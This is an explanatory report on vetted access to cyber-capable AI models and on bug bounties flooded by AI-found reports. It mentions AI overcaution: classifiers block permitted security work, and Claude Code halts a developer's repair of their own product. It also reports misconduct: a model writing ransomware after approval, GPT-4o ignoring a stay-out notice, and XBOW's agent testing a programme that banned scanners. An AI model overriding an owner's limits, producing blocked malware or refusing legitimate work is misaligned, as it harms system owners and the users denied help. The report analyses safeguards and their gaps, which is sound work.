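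An identity check is objective, but it only shows who somebody is, so a criminal with a clean record and a real passport could pass it. Daybreak isn't available everywhere, so an honest researcher in the wrong country could not get access. According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI has also tightened its limits on high-risk organizations and jurisdictions. Stricter criteria would keep out more criminals but also more defenders, as a stricter filter would.

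OpenAI has also moved away from its April principle as its models have become stronger. Its reviewers now use judgement to assess an applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Support staff can't overturn a failed identity verification or explain the checks behind it. Red excludes individual applicants, with a few exceptions, and GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI is choosing which organizations can use its most capable cyber models, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

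That caution is reasonable because a mistaken approval for GPT-6 Cyber could do far more damage than one for GPT-5.4-Cyber, and an organization has contracts and administrators, as well as a reputation to lose. But independent researchers find many serious flaws, and under the current rules they need an employer to get the best tools.

### Stolen accounts, resale and insiders

OpenAI's strongest safeguards are against stolen accounts. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI checks individual applicants' government ID, runs other identity checks, and considers signs such as the health of their device. Applicants must then sign in with a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy to another machine. OpenAI originally set a deadline of 1 September for this, but its help page now gives existing members until 1 October. Password logins no longer work on these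 accounts, and anyone who uses a recovery key has to wait 48 hours.

Organizations follow different rules. Red customers must enforce a single company login, so that an employee who leaves can lose access everywhere at once. For GPT-6 Cyber, the API by default accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a thief could not use a stolen API key from elsewhere. This protects well against the kind of theft that hit OpenCode. However, OpenAI's guide describes the address restriction only for GPT-6 Cyber, so a stolen key for GPT-5.6-Cyber may be more useful to a thief. An attacker who had taken over a defender's computer could also send requests from a registered address.

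OpenAI's verification checks can fail. OpenAI apologized for a technical error in the process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to apply again. The company doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people who should not have passed.

OpenAI bans members from reselling their access or passing other people's requests through it. Monitoring can help enforce the ban, since an account that suddenly investigates dozens of unrelated companies would stand out. Monitoring is less effective when customers arrange for OpenAI to keep no record of their requests. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' access to permissive models, and it now generally requires them to use an additional system, Private Safety Processing, to access GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

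Approved partners are exempt from the ban. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build the models into products and services for their own customers, according to Axios. This could bring the models to small organizations that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then relies on the partner to know who is making a request and why.

OpenAI's documents seem to conflict on whether hired penetration testers can use Daybreak. The help page allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but the onboarding guide restricts Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which is what hired testers sell. Read literally, the guide would require most testing firms to go through the partner programme even when their clients have given written permission. OpenAI should clarify this, because Red is supposed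 to serve these firms, among others.

Insiders are the hardest problem because an employee who plans to sell an exploit has a real identity, a real employer and a valid security key. OpenAI responds by limiting how many people have access and monitoring what they do. It tells administrators to keep Daybreak off by default, turn it on only for particular roles and have a person review important findings. Members also sign legal attestations, which may deter someone with a career to protect.

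Broad access makes the problem larger. If one member in a thousand were dishonest, a programme with 5,000 members would include about five such people, and one might be enough to cause a serious attack. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form, says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and are combined with other safeguards, but OpenAI has deliberately weakened some of those safeguards in Red.

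The customer can do more than the model to contain an insider or a runaway agent. OpenAI recommends running security agents in environments isolated from production systems and the open internet, with written limits on what they may access. Goller similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". An agent that can reach only the machines on an approved list can't attack anything else, whatever its user asks for. But the user can still copy an exploit out of the test environment, and a dishonest customer has no reason to set up these restrictions.

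## What Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accepts as authorization

Anthropic also loosens its cyber safeguards for users approved through its Cyber Verification Program. It checks applicants' identities and, before allowing offensive work, their professional records. Its published process does not include checking that a system's owner has agreed to a particular test. As with OpenAI's Daybreak, members can show that they are security professionals much more easily than that they have permission to attack a target.

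### From one level to three

Anthropic first mentioned the programme in April 2026, in a footnote to the launch of Project Glasswing, and opened it the same month. Until October it had one level of access, which covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. The help page from that period, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, uses two of the categories that Anthropic also applies to Fable 5. Approval unblocked high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not prohibited use, such as writing ransomware.

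According to a September approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming (imitating a real attacker to test an organization's defences) and bug bounty work by default. It would still block command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an intruder uses to control machines they have taken over. This restriction is awkward because red teams often need such servers to imitate an intruder properly.

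On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the program's single level with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The table is based on Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
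| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, ranking and validating vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests and red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Verified identity and a description of the work | Also proof of the team's or firm's record | Authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
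| Approved users | No default limit for organizations, one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, weekly keys, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

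From 15 December, Defense Access will also require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer let members use long-lived API keys.

Every tier includes the newest Mythos models. In April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release beyond a group of about 50 organizations. Individuals with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply to use its successors, but offensive work is still blocked for them. Anthropic is relying on the safeguards to separate defensive uses of the models from offensive ones.

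In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (overloading a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent. This is the only rule under which Anthropic accepts a user's description of their purpose as true.

The list is incomplete and no longer mentions ransomware or command-and-control servers. Anthropic may have relaxed its position on command-and-control servers, since Red Team Access covers adversary emulation and offensive tool development, but this is unclear from the page.

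### What each kind of evidence proves

The table ranks five authorization signals by how much they reveal about permission for a particular test, from least to most.

| Signal | What it takes to fake | What it proves | Use in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the prompt | Typing it | Almost nothing | Not evidence for approval |
| Verified identity | A false or stolen document that passes inspection | Who the applicant is | Every tier |
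| Professional credentials | A false certificate, or a false entry in a register | Training and past work | Red Team Access |
| Control over the target | Getting into the system first | The person can operate or change it | No published requirement |
| Signed scope for one test | A forged document, unless someone checks with the owner | The owner agreed to certain actions on certain systems | No document required for each test |

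Ranking these documents by how hard they are to forge would give a different order. A signed scope of work proves the most, but it is easier to forge convincingly than a passport, so it is strong evidence only once someone has confirmed it with the system's owner.

Proof of control is good evidence that someone can change a system, and usually decent evidence that they are allowed to, but it is a poor substitute for the owner's consent. Although it is hard to fake from outside, an intruder who has already broken in could supply it. So could a junior administrator who runs a server every day but has no authority to approve an attack on it.

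A person's identity and credentials provide no information about a particular target. Checking them is useful mostly as a deterrent, because someone who has submitted a passport is easier to trace and has more to lose.

A statement of authorization in the prompt ranks last, but *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) still advises users to explain that they are protecting their own project, because this should work better than a bare request to find flaws. It gives no test results, and models in the student competition refused more often when people mentioned their authorization than when they didn't.

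The programme lacks a way for users to prove that they control the code they are working on, as the case of an engineer who writes as techtipsy shows. Claude Code stopped before finishing a repair to a product that the engineer could "provably" control, and Anthropic directed the engineer to a process that asks for a passport. For someone repairing their own code, proof of control would be quicker to give and more relevant than a passport.

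Anthropic's rules allow this work. Cornelißen reports that the usage policy in force since 12 November does not prohibit security research on systems that the user owns or operates, and that a block does not by itself mean a user has broken the policy. The help page says everyday secure development needs no approval. Under these rules, techtipsy should not have had to apply. The policy depends on who owns the system, but the filter has access only to text, and Anthropic learns about the person through approval, not about the product.

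### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

The identity check is fairly strict. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original physical document and sometimes a live selfie, and rejects photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, a separate company, collects and holds the documents and photographs, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

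Anthropic prefers credentials it can check independently, such as in a public register or certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This seems stricter than the earlier programme. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Sebastian van de Meer, a German blogger and part-time security researcher, describes applying in September with a photo ID, a form about his work, and evidence that included his blog and public profiles.

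Anthropic can enforce some of the security controls directly. In the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, an administrator cannot activate Red Team Access in a workspace until the workspace's API keys are turned off. The Console also counts approved users, and if an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose Red Team Access until the number comes down. This enforces the limit effectively, but an administrator who adds one person too many could interrupt a colleague's test.

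Anthropic takes the applicant's word for other controls, including background checks and limits on outgoing network connections. The network limits may be the most important control on the list. Anthropic requires them for Red Team Access, while OpenAI only recommends this kind of isolation. But a dishonest organization could falsely claim to have the limits in place.

Anthropic also takes permission for each test on trust. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but they don't have to send the approvals. OpenAI similarly tells members who have been blocked to check for themselves that they own the target or have explicit permission to test it.

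Oddly, the evidence list for commercial testing firms includes no such confirmation, though the terms that firms accept when they apply may cover it. The requirement would be more useful for these firms than for in-house teams, because a firm that misstates its permission harms someone else, while an in-house team that does so usually harms its own employer.

The published process verifies only the organization and the person who applies. An organization with Red Team access can then add up to 74 of the applicant's colleagues from the team named in the application, and its own background checks are the main evidence about them. Team plans are eligible only for Defense Access, and on those plans the looser safeguards apply to every user in the organization, including those who do no security work.

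Applicants describe their security work, and under the earlier programme Anthropic limited approval to the uses described and reserved the right to withdraw it. Applicants can easily write a false description, but Anthropic can compare it with the account's later activity. If a firm that said it tested small retailers began studying power stations, the difference would be suspicious even if each request looked normal.

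*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), by a red teamer who joined in April, compares this with the checks US banks make on customers. Banks verify identity, establish what normal activity looks like, and examine high-risk customers more closely. The red teamer received approval within days and thought the process "wasn't exactly robust". The October tiers partly address that complaint by adding closer examination for offensive work, but Defense Access still depends mainly on identity and a description.

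### Three applicants

A bug hunter who works alone and earns rewards for reporting flaws to companies can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, a description of the work and a paid plan. The hunter should hear back within two days. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use if the hunter follows the bounty programme's rules, so the hunter doesn't need a second approval.

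The hunter's permitted uses are less clear. Defense Access includes validating vulnerabilities, while developing exploits and running penetration tests belong to Red Team Access. But validation often requires an exploit. If a company pays only after seeing a working proof of concept, the classifier could allow the hunter's work as validation or block it as exploit development.

Individuals also seem to have lost some permitted uses in October. When van de Meer applied from his private account, the portal listed basic penetration testing and red teaming among the programme's uses. New individual applicants get a stronger model, but the only tier open to them covers neither activity. Members who joined earlier keep access to the older models under the old terms.

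A testing firm with five staff and three years in business would need Red Team Access, which it must apply for from an Enterprise or API account. It can qualify by showing, in its own name, a recognized testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, authority to issue CVE numbers, or a recent credit for finding a flaw that has a CVE record. Without any of these, it must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

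The CVE credit is by far the weakest item in the first group. It shows that someone at the firm found a flaw, which is some evidence of skill but very little of how the firm treats clients. It is also easier to earn now that AI helps people find so many of them. The requirements for smaller firms are a better test of whether a business has real customers, so it is strange that a single CVE credit can replace them.

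Even after approval, the firm may test only its own systems. To work for clients, it must apply again for each service, and the target for that review is about one week. If both reviews meet their targets, the firm waits about three weeks before it can use the access for client work. Red Team reviews are currently taking longer than that. Serving clients before then breaks the terms and is grounds for removal.

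A hospital that hires outside testers would have a simpler application. Its security team could get Defense Access for reading logs, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Anthropic considers this tier suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic wants the testing firm, rather than the hospital, to apply for Red Team Access.

The hospital and the testing firm would sign a scope document that might exclude the intensive care network or forbid testing during the day. This document is the best evidence of permission in this example, but nothing in the published process requires either party to show it to Anthropic, or the hospital to confirm the firm's claims. The firm's model would have the same loosened safeguards whether it was testing the agreed systems or the excluded ones.

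Medical equipment makes the case harder. Anthropic lists flight systems, power grids and transfers between banks as examples of work for Specialized Access, and it prohibits physical damage in every tier. The testers would have to ask Anthropic whether they need Specialized Access to examine a drug pump. If the answer is unclear, they have good reason to test a spare pump that is not connected to a patient.

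### Privacy, delay and exclusion

Members must normally let Anthropic keep their traffic and, by default, let people review what automated systems flag. This is an unusually large concession for security teams, because their requests may describe unpatched flaws in their own products or, for a testing firm, in a client's. A hospital's logs could also contain patient information. Cornelißen advises teams to decide whether to accept these terms with the colleagues responsible for privacy and security.

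Anthropic has good reason for the rule, because a programme that grants permission on trust needs more monitoring than most. It has also loosened the rule somewhat. In April the application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations whose data Anthropic had agreed not to keep. By July these organizations could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Now an organization that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention.

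*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public testing on 24 November. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic plans to let eligible programme members use it once it is generally available. This would remove much of the objection for large companies, but an individual researcher probably has no such storage.

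Waiting times have varied. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a lone researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under the earlier programme. The target wait was two business days in July and seven in early October, after the new tiers opened. Two days is reasonable for planned work but far too slow during a break-in. A team that worked as fast as Hugging Face did in July, but applied only after being blocked, could spend most of its investigation waiting. Rejected applicants must wait a week before reapplying.

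The limits on client work are strictest where Anthropic would not know who was using the model. In a managed service, the member's own staff use the model and give the customer finished results, such as a report or repaired code. Since early October, Anthropic has also begun accepting applications for defensive products that customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. This is reasonable, because those customers would get some access to the less restricted model without going through the checks.

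Earlier in the year, developers who used Claude through another company's software sometimes had no way to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the support forum for the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complains that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable in Cursor. Anthropic's form referred the developer to Cursor, which replied that it was working on verification and would offer it first to large customers. Anthropic now offers the lower two tiers through outside platforms, but applicants still need an enrolment link from the platform.

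Specialized Access adds a government review. Anthropic examines every new applicant "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time for a decision. Existing Glasswing members join the tier without new approval for current models. Outside checks make sense for a tool meant for attacking power grids, and officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic cannot. But Anthropic doesn't explain what the government contributes or whether it can veto an application. A European grid operator would be asking a foreign government, at least indirectly, for help testing its own network. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly that government could shut out foreign users.

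The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives further reasons for turning organizations away. Anthropic considers whether somebody could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel a member to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. An honest company can fail these tests because of where it operates or who its customers are. The tests are still relevant to misuse, because genuine authorization offers little protection if someone else can take over the account.

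### Blocks that continue after approval

Anthropic warns approved members of every tier that the model may still refuse permitted work or a classifier may block it, and attributes this to safeguards it is still refining. The warning includes no error rate, so an applicant cannot estimate how much the programme would help.

An approval applies to one Anthropic organization, so a researcher who signs in to a personal account instead of an employer's gets the ordinary safeguards. A researcher can also be blocked because an administrator forgot to turn on their access or because the task requires a higher tier. Anthropic's September email tells members to check that they are using the right account and that the work isn't prohibited before reporting a false positive.

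The remaining blocks are harder for a member to prevent. According to van de Meer, the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory of earlier conversations. Opus 5.5's safeguards flagged one of his sessions although he had no offensive task in mind, and a less capable model took over. He had run into similar interruptions while tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. This was before he applied, but approved members could have the same problem. Someone analysing ransomware under Defense Access has to show the model ransomware code, which a classifier may flag as an attempt to write it.

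Van de Meer supports the restrictions even though they interrupted his harmless work. He uses Claude to understand proofs of concept and write reports, and said he would have worried more if Anthropic had no barrier. Techtipsy, whose harmless work was also interrupted, objected to the delay, the loss of privacy and the chance of rejection, and finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union.

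The red teamer who compared the programme with a bank reported the opposite failure, saying that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware after they were approved in April, even though ransomware was supposed to remain blocked. This is weak evidence about the current tiers because it is one person's experience with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. But a filter that produces unwanted blocks can still miss requests it should stop.

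### Permission that software can check

An agent would depend less on its user's word if it could check the target for permission. The stay-out notice in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, the experiment with the disk space check, is a simple signal of this kind. Whoever controls the server decides whether to display the notice, so it is better evidence of the owner's wishes than a sentence in the prompt. But the notice can only forbid access, and its absence does not grant permission.

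The agent also has to give the notice enough weight when it is told in its instructions that the owner has authorized the work, and GPT-4o usually didn't. Stopping is safer when the two conflict, but it would also hinder a tester whose client had given permission and forgotten to remove the notice.

Anthropic already uses software to verify that applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider administer their cloud accounts. The applicant runs a command or completes a setup step in the account, which requires far less trust than a written assurance. Anthropic uses the result to decide which accounts receive the looser safeguards but, under its published rules, not which systems those accounts may attack.

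## Bug bounty rules when AI does the searching

In a bug bounty, an organization publishes advance permission for strangers to attack certain systems, sets rules, and pays for the flaws they report. An AI agent can read those rules before it starts. In 2025 an automated tester from the company XBOW worked in roughly this way and reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organizations. By 2026 automated searching was producing more reports than people could comfortably check. The curl project stopped paying for reports, GitHub lowered its public rewards, and Google paused part of its bounty until 2027.

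### How a bounty permits an attack

A penetration test usually rests on a contract between two parties who know each other. A bug bounty gives similar permission to anyone who follows its terms, the most important of which is the scope. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes a typical scope. Google's open-source programme covers the latest versions of software in its public code repositories and the repositories' own settings. Rewards range from $100 to $31,337, depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project.

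Programmes also typically ban overloading a service, deceiving staff or reading other people's data. Disclosure terms set out when the finder may publish. Many programmes add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Without permission, the same probing could break laws against unauthorized access.

A safe harbour binds only the organization that offers it. It cannot stop a public prosecutor from bringing charges, and it doesn't cover another company's server that a researcher reaches by following a connection out of the listed systems.

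In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, where the evidence shows that the accused intended and carried out good-faith security research. Good-faith research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

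This is a policy, not a law, so the department can change it without asking Congress. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

Legal protection for security researchers is uneven across Europe. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no defence for security research, though in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 encourages but doesn't require member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers. Portugal went further in December 2025 by exempting researchers who do no more than necessary, report promptly and seek no economic gain beyond their normal professional pay. The last condition might exclude bounty hunters if read strictly.

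HackerOne has also tried to extend legal protection to outsiders who study the safety and unexpected behaviour of AI systems. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes the framework, which is voluntary. It deals with research on AI systems, whereas most of the trouble in bounties this year came from researchers using AI as a tool.

### XBOW's climb up the ranking

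XBOW entered its tester in HackerOne programmes as an outsider, without inside knowledge or access to the targets' source code. HackerOne's co-founder Prins says in *Welcome, Hackbots* that an early version reached 11th place in the US ranking with 65 reports. The tester later took first place in that ranking, and XBOW (2025) reports that it led the global ranking by August.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how language models, with some help from staff, turned the programmes' written scopes and policies into a database. Other software ranked the targets by features such as login forms and the number of reachable pages, and grouped near-identical sites so that the tester would not spend time on duplicates.

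When the tester reported a possible flaw, a separate program called a validator checked it. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in a real browser and looked for evidence that the code had run. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor there who leads XBOW's work, warning against relying on a language model to confirm that a vulnerability exists. XBOW's validators sometimes use a language model, but many are fixed checks like the browser test.

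XBOW's staff then reviewed every finding before submission, because HackerOne required it. The searching was automated, but people still decided what to send.

| Outcome of XBOW's reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, with no fix required | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

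These add up to 1,044 of the "nearly 1,060" reports XBOW submitted. Programmes accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports they had decided on. The share rises to 72% if duplicates count as real flaws that somebody else reported first. Either figure is respectable, but XBOW's claim that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem is inconsistent with its own numbers. NYU gives a total of 285 vulnerabilities without explaining the difference.

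XBOW's ranking is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. XBOW can scan thousands of web applications at once, so it can collect far more results than a person who is equally good at finding any one flaw. It also focused on certain kinds of vulnerability.

XBOW also had trouble reading the rules. One programme banned automatic scanners, but XBOW tested it anyway until the programme removed XBOW. Some of the "informative" reports concerned kinds of flaw that a programme had excluded. XBOW had staff and a strong commercial reason to follow the rules, so an amateur with a borrowed agent will probably make such mistakes more often.

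### curl after the money stopped

Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, but by May it was receiving more of them than ever. Its lead developer, Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* that more than one was arriving a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

The bounty had worked well for years. Between April 2019 and its closure, it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which the separate Internet Bug Bounty project paid more than $100,000 in rewards. In the early years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025.

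Stenberg blamed reports invented by AI, but also careless human reports and people who exaggerated their findings without helping to fix anything. Disproving a false report could take a long time, and he said the effect on the maintainers' morale was serious.

Curl had tried milder remedies before ending the bounty. In May 2025 it began asking every reporter about AI use and banning anyone who sent poor AI-written reports (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to the Linux news site LWN, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming had some effect but not enough.

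The evidence is mixed on whether removing bounties fixed the quality of reports to curl. HackerOne's data showed that, before curl closed its programme, Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but had no similar rise in reports. Reports to curl fell after the closure, but the project had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Volume doubled again and the share of reports confirmed recovered to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts.

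Better models are at least as good an explanation. HackerOne attributes the start of its own AI-driven surge in reports to the release of more advanced models in February. Stenberg says that invented reports have almost disappeared since spring, and that a large number of good ones is harder to handle.

That makes sense, because a maintainer can reject a report on finding that the function it describes does not exist, while a real flaw needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, and a public advisory. By late November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty produced in nearly seven years. The 81 include flaws found through the project's own scans, not just those reported by outside researchers.

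The maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes the relief this brought and mentions only one report that arrived anyway, by private email, which he ignored. He knew of no resulting emergency. No worried company bought a support contract, although paying customers kept full service during the break.

After reopening, curl prepared fixes for 22 vulnerabilities for its October release. One was the project's first high-severity flaw since 2023. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's OSS Scanner and sent a complete test environment that reproduced the problem. curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

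The same scanner was less helpful after curl signed up for regular scans. On 5 November, it delivered 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers initially judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

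Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess and fix them. He accepts that attackers get slightly more time to exploit each flaw before users can install a new version. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so the change ends coordinated disclosure for most of what curl receives. It is a reasonable choice for a team that was close to giving up, but users bear some of the risk.

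### Cheap to write, slow to check

Bug bounties once needed no special rule to limit bad reports, because finding and describing a flaw took skill and time. Curl's average reward was about $1,150. If 5% of reports were real, a report would earn its sender about $57 on average. That is a poor return on a day's work but a good one on a few minutes with an agent. The sender also loses almost nothing if the report is false, while a maintainer may spend hours checking it.

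Paying only the first person to report a flaw can discourage researchers from checking their findings, because someone who stops to check may lose the reward to someone who doesn't. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's head of operations, Tony Lee (2026), explains that researchers run similar AI tools over the same open-source code, which produces more duplicate reports. Some people use automation to claim common flaws as soon as a programme opens, before showing that the flaws do any harm.

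Queues at Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, grew by 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd linked some of the offending accounts to security organizations that seemed to be training AI systems. These organizations sent thin reports from several accounts and used the reviewers' verdicts, in effect free training labels, to teach a model which findings were valid.

Bug bounty platforms are also automating the checking of reports. HackerOne's third quarter of 2026 was its busiest ever, with 2.3 times as many reports as a year earlier. In October it processed about 2.4 times as many as in the previous October, so its capacity has roughly kept up. AI agents now handle nearly half the volume by closing obvious spam, duplicates and reports with no security value. HackerOne says the agents match or beat its human analysts on these easy decisions, but it gives no error rate. Researchers can get a human review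 by commenting on a closed report, but a discouraged beginner may not think to do so.

Faster checking gives the person who reported a flaw a quicker verdict. Confirmed flaws also reach maintainers sooner, adding to the backlog they already have from large-scale scanning.

### When an agent leaves its scope

A false report wastes time, but an agent testing live systems can also do damage. Suppose an agent has one wrong address in its target list and sends it 20 requests a second. After ten minutes, the agent has sent 12,000 requests to a company that never agreed to a test. A human tester with the same wrong address would probably send far fewer, and might notice the unfamiliar company name on the login page.

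An agent can easily collect addresses it shouldn't test. XBOW's system expanded the published domains into longer lists of subdomains, which is normal practice, but a subdomain can lead to a server that another firm runs. A person should therefore check each addition to the list of approved addresses, even if the agent can't connect to any others.

HackerOne's principles make the operator responsible for what the agent does. They require due diligence and don't excuse a breach of the rules because the software chose the action. This is the right starting point, since the operator decides when to run the agent and can stop it. But a platform's main sanction is closing the operator's account, which doesn't help a company whose service the agent took down.

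The main US hacking offence requires intentional access without authorization, and the 2022 policy also depends on the accused's intent. An operator who set sensible limits and stopped at the first warning could argue that the breach was an accident. That argument is weaker if the agent has gone out of scope before and the operator runs it again unchanged. The injured company might still sue, and HackerOne's principles don't settle how to divide blame among the operator, the tool's seller and the model's developer.

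### What the programmes now require

HackerOne tightened its code of conduct in 2026. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the tool maker pwnkit, lists invented web addresses, missing proofs of concept, fabricated patches and excessive traffic among the new offences. A programme's ban on automated tools applies even to good findings, though HackerOne's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* advises programmes to reconsider such bans and judge reports by their quality. An agent therefore has to check each programme's policy, as XBOW found.

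Few of these rules depend on knowing whether someone used AI. An exception is Django, a widely used web framework, which requires reporters to verify the flaw, name any AI tools they used and explain what they used them for (rules reproduced in Willison, 2025). Curl's experience suggests that only honest people will follow the disclosure rule, but a maintainer can at least test whether the flaw is real.

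Large companies have mostly changed who may report and how much they pay. GitHub (2026) split its bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one with higher rewards. Apple's limit on open reports raised concerns about delays to credible ones, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026). Google has cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of what they were, according to SecurityWeek, but expects its total payments to rise.

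| Organization | Rule or change | Effect on reporters |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | A person must validate an agent's findings before submission | Identity check before reporting to any bounty; permanent ban for a third offence |
| Bugcrowd | The human researcher answers for accuracy | Identity check after 10 invalid reports; possible 30-day suspension after 10 in a row; permanent ban for farming reports |
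| GitHub | New reward tables and a reputation threshold since July 2026 | Up to four initial reports for people without a record |
| Google, open source | No new reports of product flaws since October 2026 | An update due in early 2027; supply-chain reports still accepted |
| Google, Chrome | Lower rewards for some individual flaws | Up to $250,000 for a complete chain of exploits |
| Apple | Cap on open reports since August 2026 | Credible findings may have to wait |
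| curl | No rewards since February 2026 | Private reporting only for high and critical flaws |

For months before the pause, Google had praised AI for finding bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The company complained that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. This may still be consistent with Stenberg's view that the rubbish has gone, because even at curl's improved rate, about 84% of reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Many describe real but harmless bugs, and Google may be getting a lot of those too. Google also still paid for reports, so it may have attracted more careless ones.

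### What the remedies do to newcomers

A refundable deposit would be fairer than the fee some people have suggested charging reporters, since only those whose reports were rejected would lose it. At curl's old average reward, a deposit of about $60 would eliminate the expected profit from a report with a 5% chance of success. Someone who was right 15% of the time would still gain on average, but would have a 52% chance of losing the first four deposits, or $240.

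A security company could easily afford the $240, but a deposit might deter a student from sending even a first report. Stenberg rejected charging for similar reasons, and because international payments and refunds would create more work. If a project no longer pays rewards, people would have to risk their own money to help it.

GitHub's reputation threshold is free for newcomers and gives them four tries, which are usually enough for a careful reporter. Someone whose reports are right half the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in four. At 15%, the chance is only 48%, so a beginner as accurate as curl's average reporter may run out of tries without a success. A duplicate uses up a try even when the research was good.

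Thresholds also need identity checks, because otherwise a banned user can open a new account and submit another four reports. Those checks exclude people who can't or won't provide documents. Many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms, and Stenberg argues that a reporter's age, employer and country don't matter.

GitHub's two reward tables also put newcomers at a disadvantage. A critical flaw pays $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the private one. A newcomer can qualify for the private programme with one critical finding, but earns only the public rate for it. This rewards loyalty, but it may also lead talented beginners to look elsewhere.

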